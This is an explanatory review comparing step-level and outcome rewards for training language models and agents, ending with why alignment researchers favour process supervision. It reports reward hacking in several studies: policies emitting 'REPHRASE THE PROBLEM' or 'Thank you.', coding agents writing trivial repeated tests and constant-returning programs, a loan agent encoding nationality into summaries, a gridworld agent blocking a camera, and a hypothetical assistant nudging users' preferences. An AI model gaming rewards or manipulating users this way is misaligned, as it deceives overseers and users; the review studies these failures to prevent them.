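Several methods have produced better models with step rewards than with outcome rewards after the same number of training updates. This comparison leaves out the cost of producing the step rewards, which can far exceed the cost of the rest of training. When Singh and colleagues gave both approaches the same budget on maths problems, the step-reward method that had been ahead fell well behind. Step rewards have done better on tasks where an agent takes many actions, but the published comparisons there count only part of the cost.

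### Early gains

Setlur and colleagues reported the first large gain from using a process reward model in reinforcement learning, after *DeepSeekMath* had found an improvement of only 1–2%. They trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on maths problems, rewarding both right answers and progress as measured by a separate prover. Both models were more than 7% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone and learned five to six times faster, measured in training iterations. The models also solved more problems than their outcome-trained counterparts when allowed up to 128 tries. With 64 or more tries, the outcome-trained 2-billion-parameter model did worse than the model it started from, probably because its attempts had become too similar.

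These figures don't include the many sampled solutions and continuations needed to train the progress model. The gain also depended on rewarding the change in the prover's chance of success. When the reward was the chance itself, the policy began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", a step that makes no progress but earns a reward on any problem the prover can probably solve.

VinePPO estimates the value of each step by sampling continuations, and Kazemnejad and colleagues did measure how long it took. They compared it with PPO on the same hardware, using settings tuned for PPO. These are the savings in reaching PPO's best accuracy:

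| Model | Updates needed | Time per update | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.8 times fewer | Up to 2 times longer | 1.51 times less |
| RhoMath 1.1B | 9 times fewer | Up to 5 times longer | 3.0 times less |

VinePPO still beat PPO, but by much less than when the two are compared by number of updates. PPO is also a fairly slow baseline because it has to train a critic. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than GRPO too, but that comparison gave each method 64 rollouts per problem and didn't count VinePPO's continuations.

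Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning, a network that starts out random gains most from making more attempts, but a language model that is already capable might gain more from fewer, more accurate updates. If they are right, sampling continuations is a good use of computation even when it allows far fewer updates.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the objections to process reward models

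*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models:

1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
3. A learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes further resources.

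The developers add that their failure doesn't rule out using the approach to produce good reasoning models. They tried it early in the project, when outcome training also failed to improve models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Outcome training later worked well on larger models. They may therefore have tested their process reward models on a weak policy.

The third objection has held up fairly well. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on process rewards alone always collapsed, although a few answer checks prevented this in the main runs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports that PRIME, which keeps retraining its reward model, also discards prompts whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. Comparing PRIME with an outcome-only method that lacks this filter therefore tests the step rewards and the filter together.

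Reference solutions are one way around the second objection. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school maths problems with worked reference solutions. Their step reward was the fraction of the model's steps whose calculation matched the reference solution, with a penalty if the model wrote more than 1.5 times as many steps as the solution had. Before training, the model answered 33.1% of test questions correctly.

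| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |

This step reward takes very little compute, and it beat the answer check by ten points. But it also gave the policy information about the intermediate results in the worked solutions, which the answer check didn't have. GRPO received the fraction as a single score for the whole rollout, so the gain came from partial credit, not from crediting steps individually. Palandye and colleagues suggest that performance dropped at a weight of 0.1 because the two signals conflicted, but the drop could also be variation between training runs.

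The model with the best answers had the worst reasoning. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of its solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for the model trained on answers alone and 60% for the model with a weight of 0.9 on steps. It tended to write long solutions that contradicted themselves, since a reward for matching individual calculations doesn't require them to be consistent with each other.

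Monte-Carlo rewards avoid all three of DeepSeek's objections. A developer can cut the text at fixed positions without deciding what counts as a step, has to check only the final answer, and doesn't need a learned reward model that could be exploited or need retraining. The remaining problem is the compute needed to generate the continuations.

### A comparison with equal budgets

Singh and colleagues measured this computation in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They did 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Before each study, they wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They gave every method the same budget, measured in both generated tokens and GPU hours. The token count included continuations and discarded rollouts.

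To compute the Monte-Carlo reward, the researchers cut each rollout at five points and sample four continuations from each point. If the cuts are evenly spaced, a continuation is on average half as long as a full rollout, so the 20 continuations use about as many tokens as ten full rollouts. Continuations should then account for ten of every eleven tokens, or 91%, which is the share the researchers measured.

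With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, outcome-only GRPO made 584 updates to Qwen2.5-1.5B, their main model. Training with the Monte-Carlo reward made 50. The result depends entirely on what the two methods have in common:

| What was equal | Accuracy with the Monte-Carlo reward, compared with outcome-only |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | 1.5 points higher |
| Generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |
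| Training time | 7.8 points lower |

The gap is smaller when measured in training time because some tokens take less time to process than others. The Monte-Carlo reward's continuations are fast because a GPU can generate many in parallel and the model never trains on them. Using up the token budget took 0.14 hours with the Monte-Carlo reward and 0.43 hours with outcome-only training, which spent most of its time on updates.

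The deficit at equal tokens was 8 to 10 points on three Qwen3 models, 9.8 points on grade-school problems, and 6.6 points when solutions could be up to 768 tokens long instead of 380. The 380-token limit cut off 73% of the model's initial attempts, so part of what every run learned was to finish in time, and a method with more updates could learn this sooner. The 768-token limit cut off only 20%, which could explain the smaller deficit.

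### Cheaper step rewards

The Monte-Carlo reward did better with fewer continuations. These are its deficits on twelve fresh random seeds:

| Continuations from each cut | At equal tokens | At equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.9 points | 7.8 points |
| 2 | 11.2 points | 5.1 points |
| 1 | 6.8 points | 2.2 points |

Kazemnejad and colleagues had found the opposite, with accuracy improving and training getting shorter as they went from one continuation to three and then nine. One possible reason for the difference is that VinePPO's credit consists only of the change in estimated value, so noise in the estimate goes straight into the update. Singh and colleagues add the change in value to the outcome advantage. In their experiments, the randomness of the continuations accounted for only about 4% of the update's average squared size, so extra continuations had little noise to remove.

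In another study, the researchers kept training the step-reward models until they had used as much time as outcome-only GRPO needed for its full token budget, about 1.3 hours on an A100 GPU. They allowed solutions of up to 768 tokens and tested four variants:

| Variant | Deficit at equal training time |
|---|---|
| Four continuations from each cut | 3.3 points |
| One continuation from each cut | 1.1 points |
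| Change in value as the only credit, with four updates per batch (similar to VinePPO) | 1.1 points |
| Training on the continuations as well | 5.2 points |

The deficit for one continuation could be due to chance, and the variant similar to VinePPO was about even with GRPO at an earlier point in training. So the variants that used less compute were close to outcome-only training, but none beat it. Training on the continuations to avoid wasting them made each iteration take 45 seconds instead of 6.

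A learned critic needs no continuations. Singh and colleagues used a simple one, a linear regression that predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal activations. At equal tokens, using the critic to assign step credit scored 0.4 points below outcome-only GRPO, a difference that could be chance, while using it as a baseline scored 0.7 points above. But fitting the critic added almost a quarter to training time, and at equal time the two versions scored 1.2 and 0.7 points below outcome-only GRPO, respectively.

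Cost wasn't the only problem with step rewards. The researchers' tests of different step-credit weights, described earlier, compared models after the same number of updates. No weight beat outcome-only training, and the heaviest did much worse. The researchers also did 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, and no setting with step rewards improved on the average gain from outcome rewards.

Singh and colleagues used a single batch to estimate how much one update should improve accuracy, allowing for noise. By this measure, the reward with four continuations was 1.56 times as efficient as outcome-only GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. The estimates correctly ranked the three Monte-Carlo rewards by their performance at equal tokens. But predictions of final accuracy based on them were about one to two points too high for every reward, an error as large as the gains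 people usually hope to find.

These results are evidence against the idea that a capable model needs fewer, better updates, at least for small models writing short solutions to maths problems. The equal-budget comparisons of dense rewards used only Qwen models and adapted versions of published methods. VinePPO uses nine continuations at every reasoning step and starts from models already fine-tuned on the task.

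Another weakness is that both methods used the same learning rate, chosen to keep training stable, although outcome-only GRPO made nearly twelve times as many updates as the Monte-Carlo method. A method that makes only 50 updates might do better with larger ones. In small pilot runs, reusing samples for more updates raised accuracy by 7.7 points with the Monte-Carlo reward and lowered it by 5.9 points with outcome-only GRPO, for the same number of tokens. This suggests that the Monte-Carlo runs had too few updates.

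The models could also already solve some of the training problems. The experiments therefore don't cover tasks on which a policy never succeeds.

### Choosing better prompts instead

Singh and colleagues found that a small amount of extra computation was better used to choose training prompts more carefully. The average update for a prompt is largest when the policy solves it about half the time. Their filter draws 24 candidate prompts, predicts the policy's success rate on each, and selects the six with predicted rates closest to one half, plus two at random, for training. It needs one pass of the model over each prompt and generates no text.

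With the same number of tokens, the filter improved accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the same training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. These gains are small but well supported. Each is an average over more than 50 pairs of runs, and they also appeared on 1,543 problems that no earlier study had used. Choosing at random from the same candidates gave no such gain.

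The other four models didn't improve significantly with the same range of problems. The filter added groups with both successes and failures on every model, but the number it added didn't predict the gain. A better predictor was whether the policy would fail on the candidates more often than not. If so, choosing prompts with success rates near one half makes training easier on average, and otherwise it makes training harder.

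The researchers tested this by aiming the filter at prompts with a predicted success rate of one quarter, and the gain disappeared on both models. Five of their six preregistered tests agreed with the explanation. In the sixth, a small Llama model was expected to improve but didn't clearly do so.

The filter mainly speeds up training. With it, both models needed only 78% of the tokens to reach outcome-only GRPO's final accuracy. When Singh and colleagues doubled the training budget for Qwen3-0.6B, the filter's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5. Doubling the learning rate for outcome-only training on this model worked as well as the filter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the higher rate also had to decay during training. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore make a new method look almost two points better than it is, and many reported gains from step rewards are not much larger.

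A common alternative to this filter is to generate rollouts first and then discard uniform groups. It scored 1.8 points lower than ordinary GRPO because the discarded rollouts counted towards the budget.

### Agents on long tasks

Step rewards should help most when an agent takes many actions before it gets a result, since one bad action can ruin an otherwise good attempt.

Monte-Carlo rewards also take more compute as tasks get longer. Sampling k continuations from each of n steps generates about as much extra text as kn/2 full rollouts. For a 30-step task with four continuations per step, that is 60 extra rollouts for each one the policy trains on. Kazemnejad and colleagues could restart a maths solution from any point by feeding the text back into the model. Restarting an agent that has changed a database or filled in a web form also requires restoring the software to its earlier state.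 Researchers who work on agents have therefore looked for reward signals that are easier to compute.

When several existing rollouts pass through the same state, such as the same web page, GiGPO compares the actions taken there. This gives some of the information that sampling continuations from that state would provide, without the extra sampling. It works only if rollouts often reach identical states, which rarely happens in open-ended conversation.

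iStar is the implicit-reward method for agents from *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*. Liu and colleagues tested it on WebShop, the simulated shopping site, and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't undo its mistakes. They combined it with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others. The table gives success rates averaged over three seeds:

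| Method | Source of step credit | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| RLOO | None | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| PRIME | Implicit reward for each token | 81.5% | not tested |
| GiGPO | Repeated states | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | Implicit reward for each action | 86.5% | 91.7% |

iStar had the best average on both tasks, although its lead over GiGPO on WebShop is within the variation between seeds. PRIME's lead over GRPO is too.

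The gains were smaller on SOTOPIA, where agents pursue social goals in conversation and another model judges how well they do. The paper describes improvements of 14% and 48% on hard scenarios, but the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale, which are relative gains of about 2% and 7%.

On WebShop, iStar reached plain RLOO's score in 105 training steps, about half as many as RLOO needed. iStar needs no extra rollouts, but it has to train and store a second model, which the step count doesn't measure.

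Liu and colleagues also compared several ways of adding the step signal, using one seed for each:

| Training signal | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| With the puzzle's own step rewards | not applicable | 87.5% |
| With iStar's scores added to the final reward | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| With a separate score for each token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
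| With step advantages added to the rollout's advantage (iStar) | 89.1% | 93.0% |

Adding the scores to the final reward only helps rank whole rollouts, but it raised WebShop performance by 4.7 points. Adding step advantages raised it by another 7.8. More precise credit seems to have helped here, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' retail experiment it removed the benefit of partial credit. One seed is weak evidence for the size of these gains, especially since iStar's 89.1% is well above its three-seed average.

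The paper explains the result by saying that step rewards should depend on final success, but iStar adds step advantages whether or not the rollout succeeds. A more likely explanation is that iStar keeps the step and outcome signals separate until after normalisation and assigns credit more finely.

Agents that search for information have also learned from fewer examples with step rewards. In *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ReasonRAG with rewards for its search queries, the evidence it extracted and its answers. ReasonRAG beat Search-R1, an agent trained on outcomes, on five benchmarks, with 5,000 training examples to Search-R1's 90,000. It did not necessarily need 18 times less computation, because each example requires more sampling. ReasonRAG estimates step rewards in a Monte-Carlo style, with a penalty for extra steps, as Liu and colleagues describe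 in their paper on RSPO.

The number of turns an agent needs after training also matters. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that agents trained on outcomes did much better than their base models with plenty of turns. With few turns, the advantage shrank and sometimes reversed.

To find out why, the researchers put both models in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained model did better in only 46.8% of situations on a programming task and 42.8% on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. When a mistake was inserted first, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%, respectively. Outcome training had mostly taught the agent to recover from errors. On the programming task, the average quality of individual steps fell during training even as the success rate rose.

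Step rewards fixed much of this on FrozenLake, where a program can calculate the exact value of every move. Both exact rewards and GiGPO made the agent more reliable when it had few turns. On BFCL, a test of tool use with no exact step values, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO. The quality of the step signal therefore seems to matter more than the length of the task. Zhu and colleagues also improved results by varying the number of turns allowed during training, which requires no step rewards.

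### Feedback from a stronger teacher

A stronger model can provide a much denser signal than any of these methods. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes a response and the teacher reports how likely it would have been to write each token. The token's reward is a log-ratio like the implicit rewards described earlier, but with the teacher in place of the reward model:

$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_k(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

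where π<sub>T</sub> is the teacher and π<sub>k</sub> is the current student. With β = 1, a token to which the student gives a probability of 0.3 earns +0.69 if the teacher gives it 0.6, and −3.4 if the teacher gives it 0.01. The teacher only has to read the student's response once, so no continuations are needed.

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, asked how best to use a limited set of problems with checkable answers. They compared training a small model on them directly with this sequence:

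1. Train a larger teacher on the problems with outcome rewards.
2. Train the student to match the teacher's token probabilities on solutions the teacher wrote.
3. Have the student write its own solutions, and train it with the teacher's token-level feedback.

The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher had 8 billion parameters. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems that are easier than AIME's.

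| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Full sequence | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| Without training the teacher first | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Without step 2 | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| Without step 3 | 76.0% | 22.4% |

The full sequence worked better than training the student directly, but only if the teacher had first learned from outcome rewards. With a teacher that lacked this training, the student did worse than with direct training, even though the teacher was much larger. The same pattern held for a Llama student with a teacher almost nine times its size. The student scored 55.4% with the untrained teacher, 59.8% with direct training and 62.1% with the trained teacher. The pattern also held in programming, although the untrained teacher was only slightly behind direct training.

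Outcome rewards still helped the student afterwards. When Sang and colleagues held back half of the problems and used them for outcome training at the end, the MATH-500 score rose from 75.4% to 78.5%. Further training on the problems from the earlier stages raised it by only 0.3 points.

The comparison used the same problems for both approaches but not the same amount of computation. Training an 8-billion-parameter teacher takes much more computation than training a 1.7-billion-parameter student for the same number of updates. The extra computation is reasonable for a company that would train the larger model anyway or can use it to teach several students, but the comparison doesn't show that training a teacher first saves computation when only one student is needed. The method also requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens.

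*DeepSeek-R1* includes a similar comparison using a simpler form of distillation, in which the student imitates solutions written by the teacher. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same base model reached 72.6% after learning from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

Teacher feedback can't replace outcome rewards for the strongest model, because that model has no better teacher. Teacher feedback also changes the objective, since a student that maximized this reward alone would copy the teacher exactly, including its mistakes.

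### When each side has won

A step reward saves computation if it reduces the number of updates by a larger factor than it increases the computation per update. Singh and colleagues' Monte-Carlo reward made each update 1.56 times as efficient but used almost 11 times as many tokens, so it fell far short of saving computation. On the larger model, VinePPO needed 2.8 times fewer updates than PPO and each took up to twice as long, so it was faster overall. iStar needed about half as many updates as RLOO, so it saves time if each takes less than twice as long, which seems likely because it needs no extra rollouts. The progress rewards needed about a sixth as many iterations as outcome-only training. If each iteration takes the same computation, the method saves computation overall as long as building the progress model takes less than five-sixths of the computation of the outcome-only run.

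Outcome-only training has beaten step rewards on short problems whose answers a program can check, when the model already solves some of them and generating more attempts takes little compute. Under these conditions, a developer can make up for imprecise credit assignment by training on more attempts.

Step rewards have won most convincingly when the signals were easy to obtain and closely tied to the task, such as worked solutions, exact values for the moves in a game, or repeated visits to the same state. Learned rewards have also done well on long agent tasks, but not in comparisons that gave both methods the same total budget. Teacher feedback has won when checkable problems were scarce and a better-trained model from the same family was available.

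Cheap computation doesn't help outcome-only training if the developer also cares how the agent reaches its answer. In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a supervising model calls specialist agents to gather evidence and then assigns a validity class according to a clinical procedure. Outcome-only training raised the accuracy of the final class from 31.4% to 78.6%. But the supervisor's accuracy in calling the right agents fell from 18.6% to 11.4%, and a combined measure of how accurately and completely it identified the evidence fell from 0.353 to 0.184. More rollouts scored only on the final class would still not reward the supervisor for following the procedure.

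## Why have alignment researchers wanted to supervise the process?

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend. They have wanted to reward intermediate steps because they worry that a model trained only on final results will learn to produce results that look good to whoever measures them, using methods nobody would approve of. Faster learning doesn't address this worry and could make the problem worse.

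Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for supervising the process in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for the non-profit research lab Ought. They describe a spectrum from outcome-based systems, which developers optimise as a whole for their final results, to process-based systems, which developers build from steps that people understand and supervise directly. People already trust some things because of the process behind them. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

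### Tasks with no outcome to learn from

Stuhlmüller and Byun's first argument is that if developers could train only on outcomes, AI would improve much faster at persuasion than at long-range forecasting. Outcome training needs results to learn from, and these are easy to collect for tasks such as persuading someone in a short conversation or keeping people watching videos, but hard or impossible to collect for tasks such as predicting the effects of a vaccine over decades or choosing a good policy on AI.

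The proposed remedy is to break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, for instance, a system could

1. clarify the question, including the kind of supplement and the benefit the person hopes for;
2. search for relevant studies;
3. check whether each study is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, whether its participants resemble the person, and whether it has a low risk of bias;
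4. discard the studies that fail any of these checks;
5. summarise what the remaining studies found.

People can demonstrate or grade each of these steps today, without waiting to see what happens to anyone who takes the supplements.

This works only if someone can find a good way to break down the task, which was also a limitation of the ten-step example. Ought suggests that the system could learn to break down tasks itself, since people can supervise that too.

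### Outcome measures that a model can game

The second argument is that supervising the process is safer. Developers train on proxies, which don't fully distinguish what is good from what seems good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that sufficiently capable systems will eventually raise their scores by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, if that is easier than doing the job well. Training that never uses the outcome measure can't reward the model for gaming that measure.

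The sparsity argument, by contrast, takes the final reward as given and concerns how a policy can learn to earn it sooner. Uesato and colleagues describe a case in which the two arguments lead to different conclusions. An assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction might influence them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

Suppose one message nudges a user towards simpler requests, and this raises the average rating of the rest of the conversation from 6 to 8 out of 10. A Monte-Carlo reward for progress would credit the message with +2, which would help the policy learn to manipulate users faster than it would from a single rating at the end. An overseer who scored the message before the user replied might object to it. Even an overseer who missed the nudge would give it no extra credit for the higher ratings that followed.

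A Monte-Carlo step reward therefore addresses the sparsity problem but not the alignment concern. Process-based supervision also doesn't have to be dense, since an overseer could score a whole plan once, before the model carries it out.

As with process reward models, one can't tell from a system's design what its rewards are based on. WebGPT answers questions by searching the web, extracting passages and writing a summary, which are steps a person can follow. But Ought places it between process-based and outcome-based systems because WebGPT learns which searches to make from people's ratings of its final answers.

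### Two early experiments

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a natural-language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school maths problems. For outcome training, they prompted the model with five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions to each problem, and fine-tuned it on those with the right final answer, repeating this for several rounds. The simplest process-based method fine-tuned the model to imitate worked solutions written by people.

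The most process-based method used the reward model trained on human step labels. The policy wrote 96 candidates for each step, the reward model picked the best one, and the policy continued from there. The researchers then fine-tuned the policy on the resulting solutions.

They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right final answer, how often people found a mistake in the reasoning. In the first two rows of the table, the system gave the most common answer among 96 attempts. In the other rows, a reward model helped choose the answer.

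| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, with a reward model choosing | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions, with a reward model choosing | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then training on step scores, with a reward model choosing | 12.9% | 3.8% |

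Outcome training produced nearly as many right answers as imitation did, although it used only one to four tokens of human-provided text per problem instead of hundreds. But at best, 12.4% of its right answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 3.8% for the method trained on step scores. Such mistakes matter a lot if, for example, a student will learn from the solution.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The two rates are 2.1% and 0.5% if a mistake counts only when both raters marked it, and 22.8% and 7.1% if one rater is enough.

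Two other results complicate the comparison. The researchers trained a model to imitate worked solutions and then trained it on final answers. With a reward model choosing among its answers, only 3.7% of the correct ones had faulty reasoning, so outcome training didn't spoil reasoning that was already good. The rate was 5.5% when they trained the prompted model using a reward model that had learned only from final answers.

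That reward model's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this might be specific to maths, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. Manipulating a user, however, can lead directly to a high rating. The experiment is a weak test of the safety argument because correct steps and good outcomes usually occurred together.

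Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and many more step labels. Their step-trained reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, choosing from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions per question, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

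These two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer comparison using smaller models trained on the same set. The model trained on step labels again performed better. The researchers suggest that Uesato and colleagues found similar final-answer accuracy with both methods because they had relatively few step labels.

Lightman and colleagues argued that supervising the process is inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Safer methods often perform worse, and this loss of performance is known as an *alignment tax*. Since supervising the process had improved performance, the researchers said its tax was negative, and they hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it.

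The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it used the scores to select among solutions from one fixed model, not to train the model with reinforcement learning. When Cheng and colleagues trained policies only on scores from a reward model fitted to the same labels, the policies ended up writing "Thank you." instead of solving problems.

### How MONA separates approval from results

An overseer's judgement of each step isn't enough if the training algorithm also credits early steps with later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method that removes this link. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, and most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind. For each step, the method does the following:

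1. The agent takes a step, such as writing one message or making one tool call.
2. The environment gives any immediate reward for that step.
3. An overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually leads to.
4. The algorithm adds the two rewards and uses the total to update the policy on that step alone.

Let r<sub>t</sub> be the immediate reward for step t and a<sub>t</sub> the overseer's approval. The credit for the step, without discounting, is

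$$\text{ordinary reinforcement learning: } \sum_{j=t}^{T} r_j\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: } r_t+a_t$$

The optimisation is short-sighted because it ignores all later rewards. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only if the overseer considers long-term consequences when rewarding each action. In practice, developers can cut each rollout into one-step episodes and use an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm.

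MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which at least two steps are needed to earn an undeserved reward and neither would be enough alone. Preventing it takes two conditions, and most step rewards meet only one of them at best:

| Training signal | Does a step get credit for later rewards? | Does its own reward depend on what it led to? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check under GRPO | Yes | Yes |
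| Human step labels, summed over later steps | Yes | No |
| Monte-Carlo progress, credited only to its own step | No | Yes |
| MONA | No | No |

The process-based training that Uesato and colleagues used also treats each step as a separate episode, so it comes close to MONA.

### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a programming task in which the agent writes tests that are used to grade its own code. In the first step, the agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model, reads a problem and writes ten tests for it. A second copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, scores the tests for validity and correctness. In the next step, the agent writes a program, and its reward is mainly the fraction of its own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

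The scorer doesn't check whether the tests cover the problem well. An agent can therefore get full marks for writing the same easy test ten times, then write a program that passes only that test.

Suppose a program written for ten varied tests is 200 characters long and passes six, while one written for ten copies of an easy test is 50 characters long and passes all ten. The tests are correct in both cases and earn 0.1, because the researchers weighted test-writing a tenth as much as the program.

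| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training strongly favours the easy tests. MONA is indifferent because the program's reward has no effect on the update for the test-writing step.

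The researchers trained ten agents with each method on 649 problems and tested them on 500 others. Both methods used the same rewards, so the only difference was whether the program's reward flowed back to the tests. They also prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, since it was already too good at such problems to improve much.

With ordinary training, the agents' measured reward rose, but their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. After about 500 training steps, an agent asked to sort a list wrote ten copies of a test in which the list was already sorted, and a program that returned the list unchanged. "return A" is eight characters shorter than "return sorted(A)", which adds 0.016 to the reward. Later in training, agents settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

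The MONA agents earned less measured reward, but their programs did much better on the separate tests. They also tried easy tests during training, but training didn't reinforce them for making the program easier to write.

The ordinary agents hacked the task even though they received a reward at each step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that standard optimisation with step-level rewards encourages a process that looks good and also earns a high outcome reward, so the agent can still learn to game the outcome.

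However, the approval in this experiment didn't favour good tests, since ten copies of an easy one would have earned full marks under MONA too. The MONA agents probably wrote varied tests because the original model tended to. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as hard-coding the answers to the tests during the programming step. The researchers argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent if developers keep the steps small enough to evaluate.

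### What happens when approval depends on outcomes

In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a reward very similar to a Monte-Carlo step reward removed the protection. The agent summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predict it 70% of the time.

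MONA agents did about as well as possible without using nationality when their reward was approval from a model that read the summary. The researchers then replaced this approval with the result of a frozen model's decision. The agent learned to write more positive or negative summaries depending on the applicant's nationality, which led the frozen model to the rewarded decision. It learned this even though no reward flowed back from its own later decision, because the step reward itself contained the outcome.

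Farquhar and colleagues list ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer judges whether a step would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, so the researchers expect that overseers will often do better by predicting how useful the step will be if the agent continues. In the least safe, the overseer lets the agent finish the task and uses the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

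*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) began to explore these options in the simplest of the original environments. An agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push only one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box, push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

Heath first confirmed the original contrast using the MONA team's released results, without repeating their full training runs. Heath then trained agents with less reliable sources of approval, including noisy and deliberately mistaken versions of the original approval, and classifiers trained to predict whether a move would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking.

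| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released results) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval (released results) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval (Heath's run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent usually failed to do anything useful, and an agent that can't push one box into the hole is unlikely to carry out the longer hack. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. More training might produce a useful agent or bring back the hacking.

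The classifiers also learned from examples labelled as hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise hacking. Heath varied the quality of approval more than its dependence on outcomes, and left approval based on sampled continuations to future work. So the loan experiment is still the more direct evidence that such approval is unsafe.

### Can overseers judge the steps?

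Process-based supervision requires someone who knows what a good step looks like. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design. Outcome training needs only measurements such as power consumption and area, while supervising the process takes detailed expertise in chip layout.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, develops this objection in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023). He discusses a version of process-based supervision from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In this version, the AI thinks for a while without access to the outside world and then proposes an action. People audit some of the proposals, without carrying them out, and train the AI on their verdicts.

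Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing a bolt supplier to ask at what temperature its factory tempers steel. This might be the right question, but an auditor couldn't tell without knowing a great deal about the design so far. Because the AI is trained only to do well in the audit, the auditor also has to pick this proposal out of perhaps a thousand similar ones as the one that moves the project forward, not just confirm that it is reasonable.

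Proposals to gather information are especially hard to judge. Suppose the AI asks to buy a copy of a laser-safety standard for $225 because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't see whether the AI is really unsure, so training would reward requests that seem likely to resolve the AI's confusion, whether or not they actually would.

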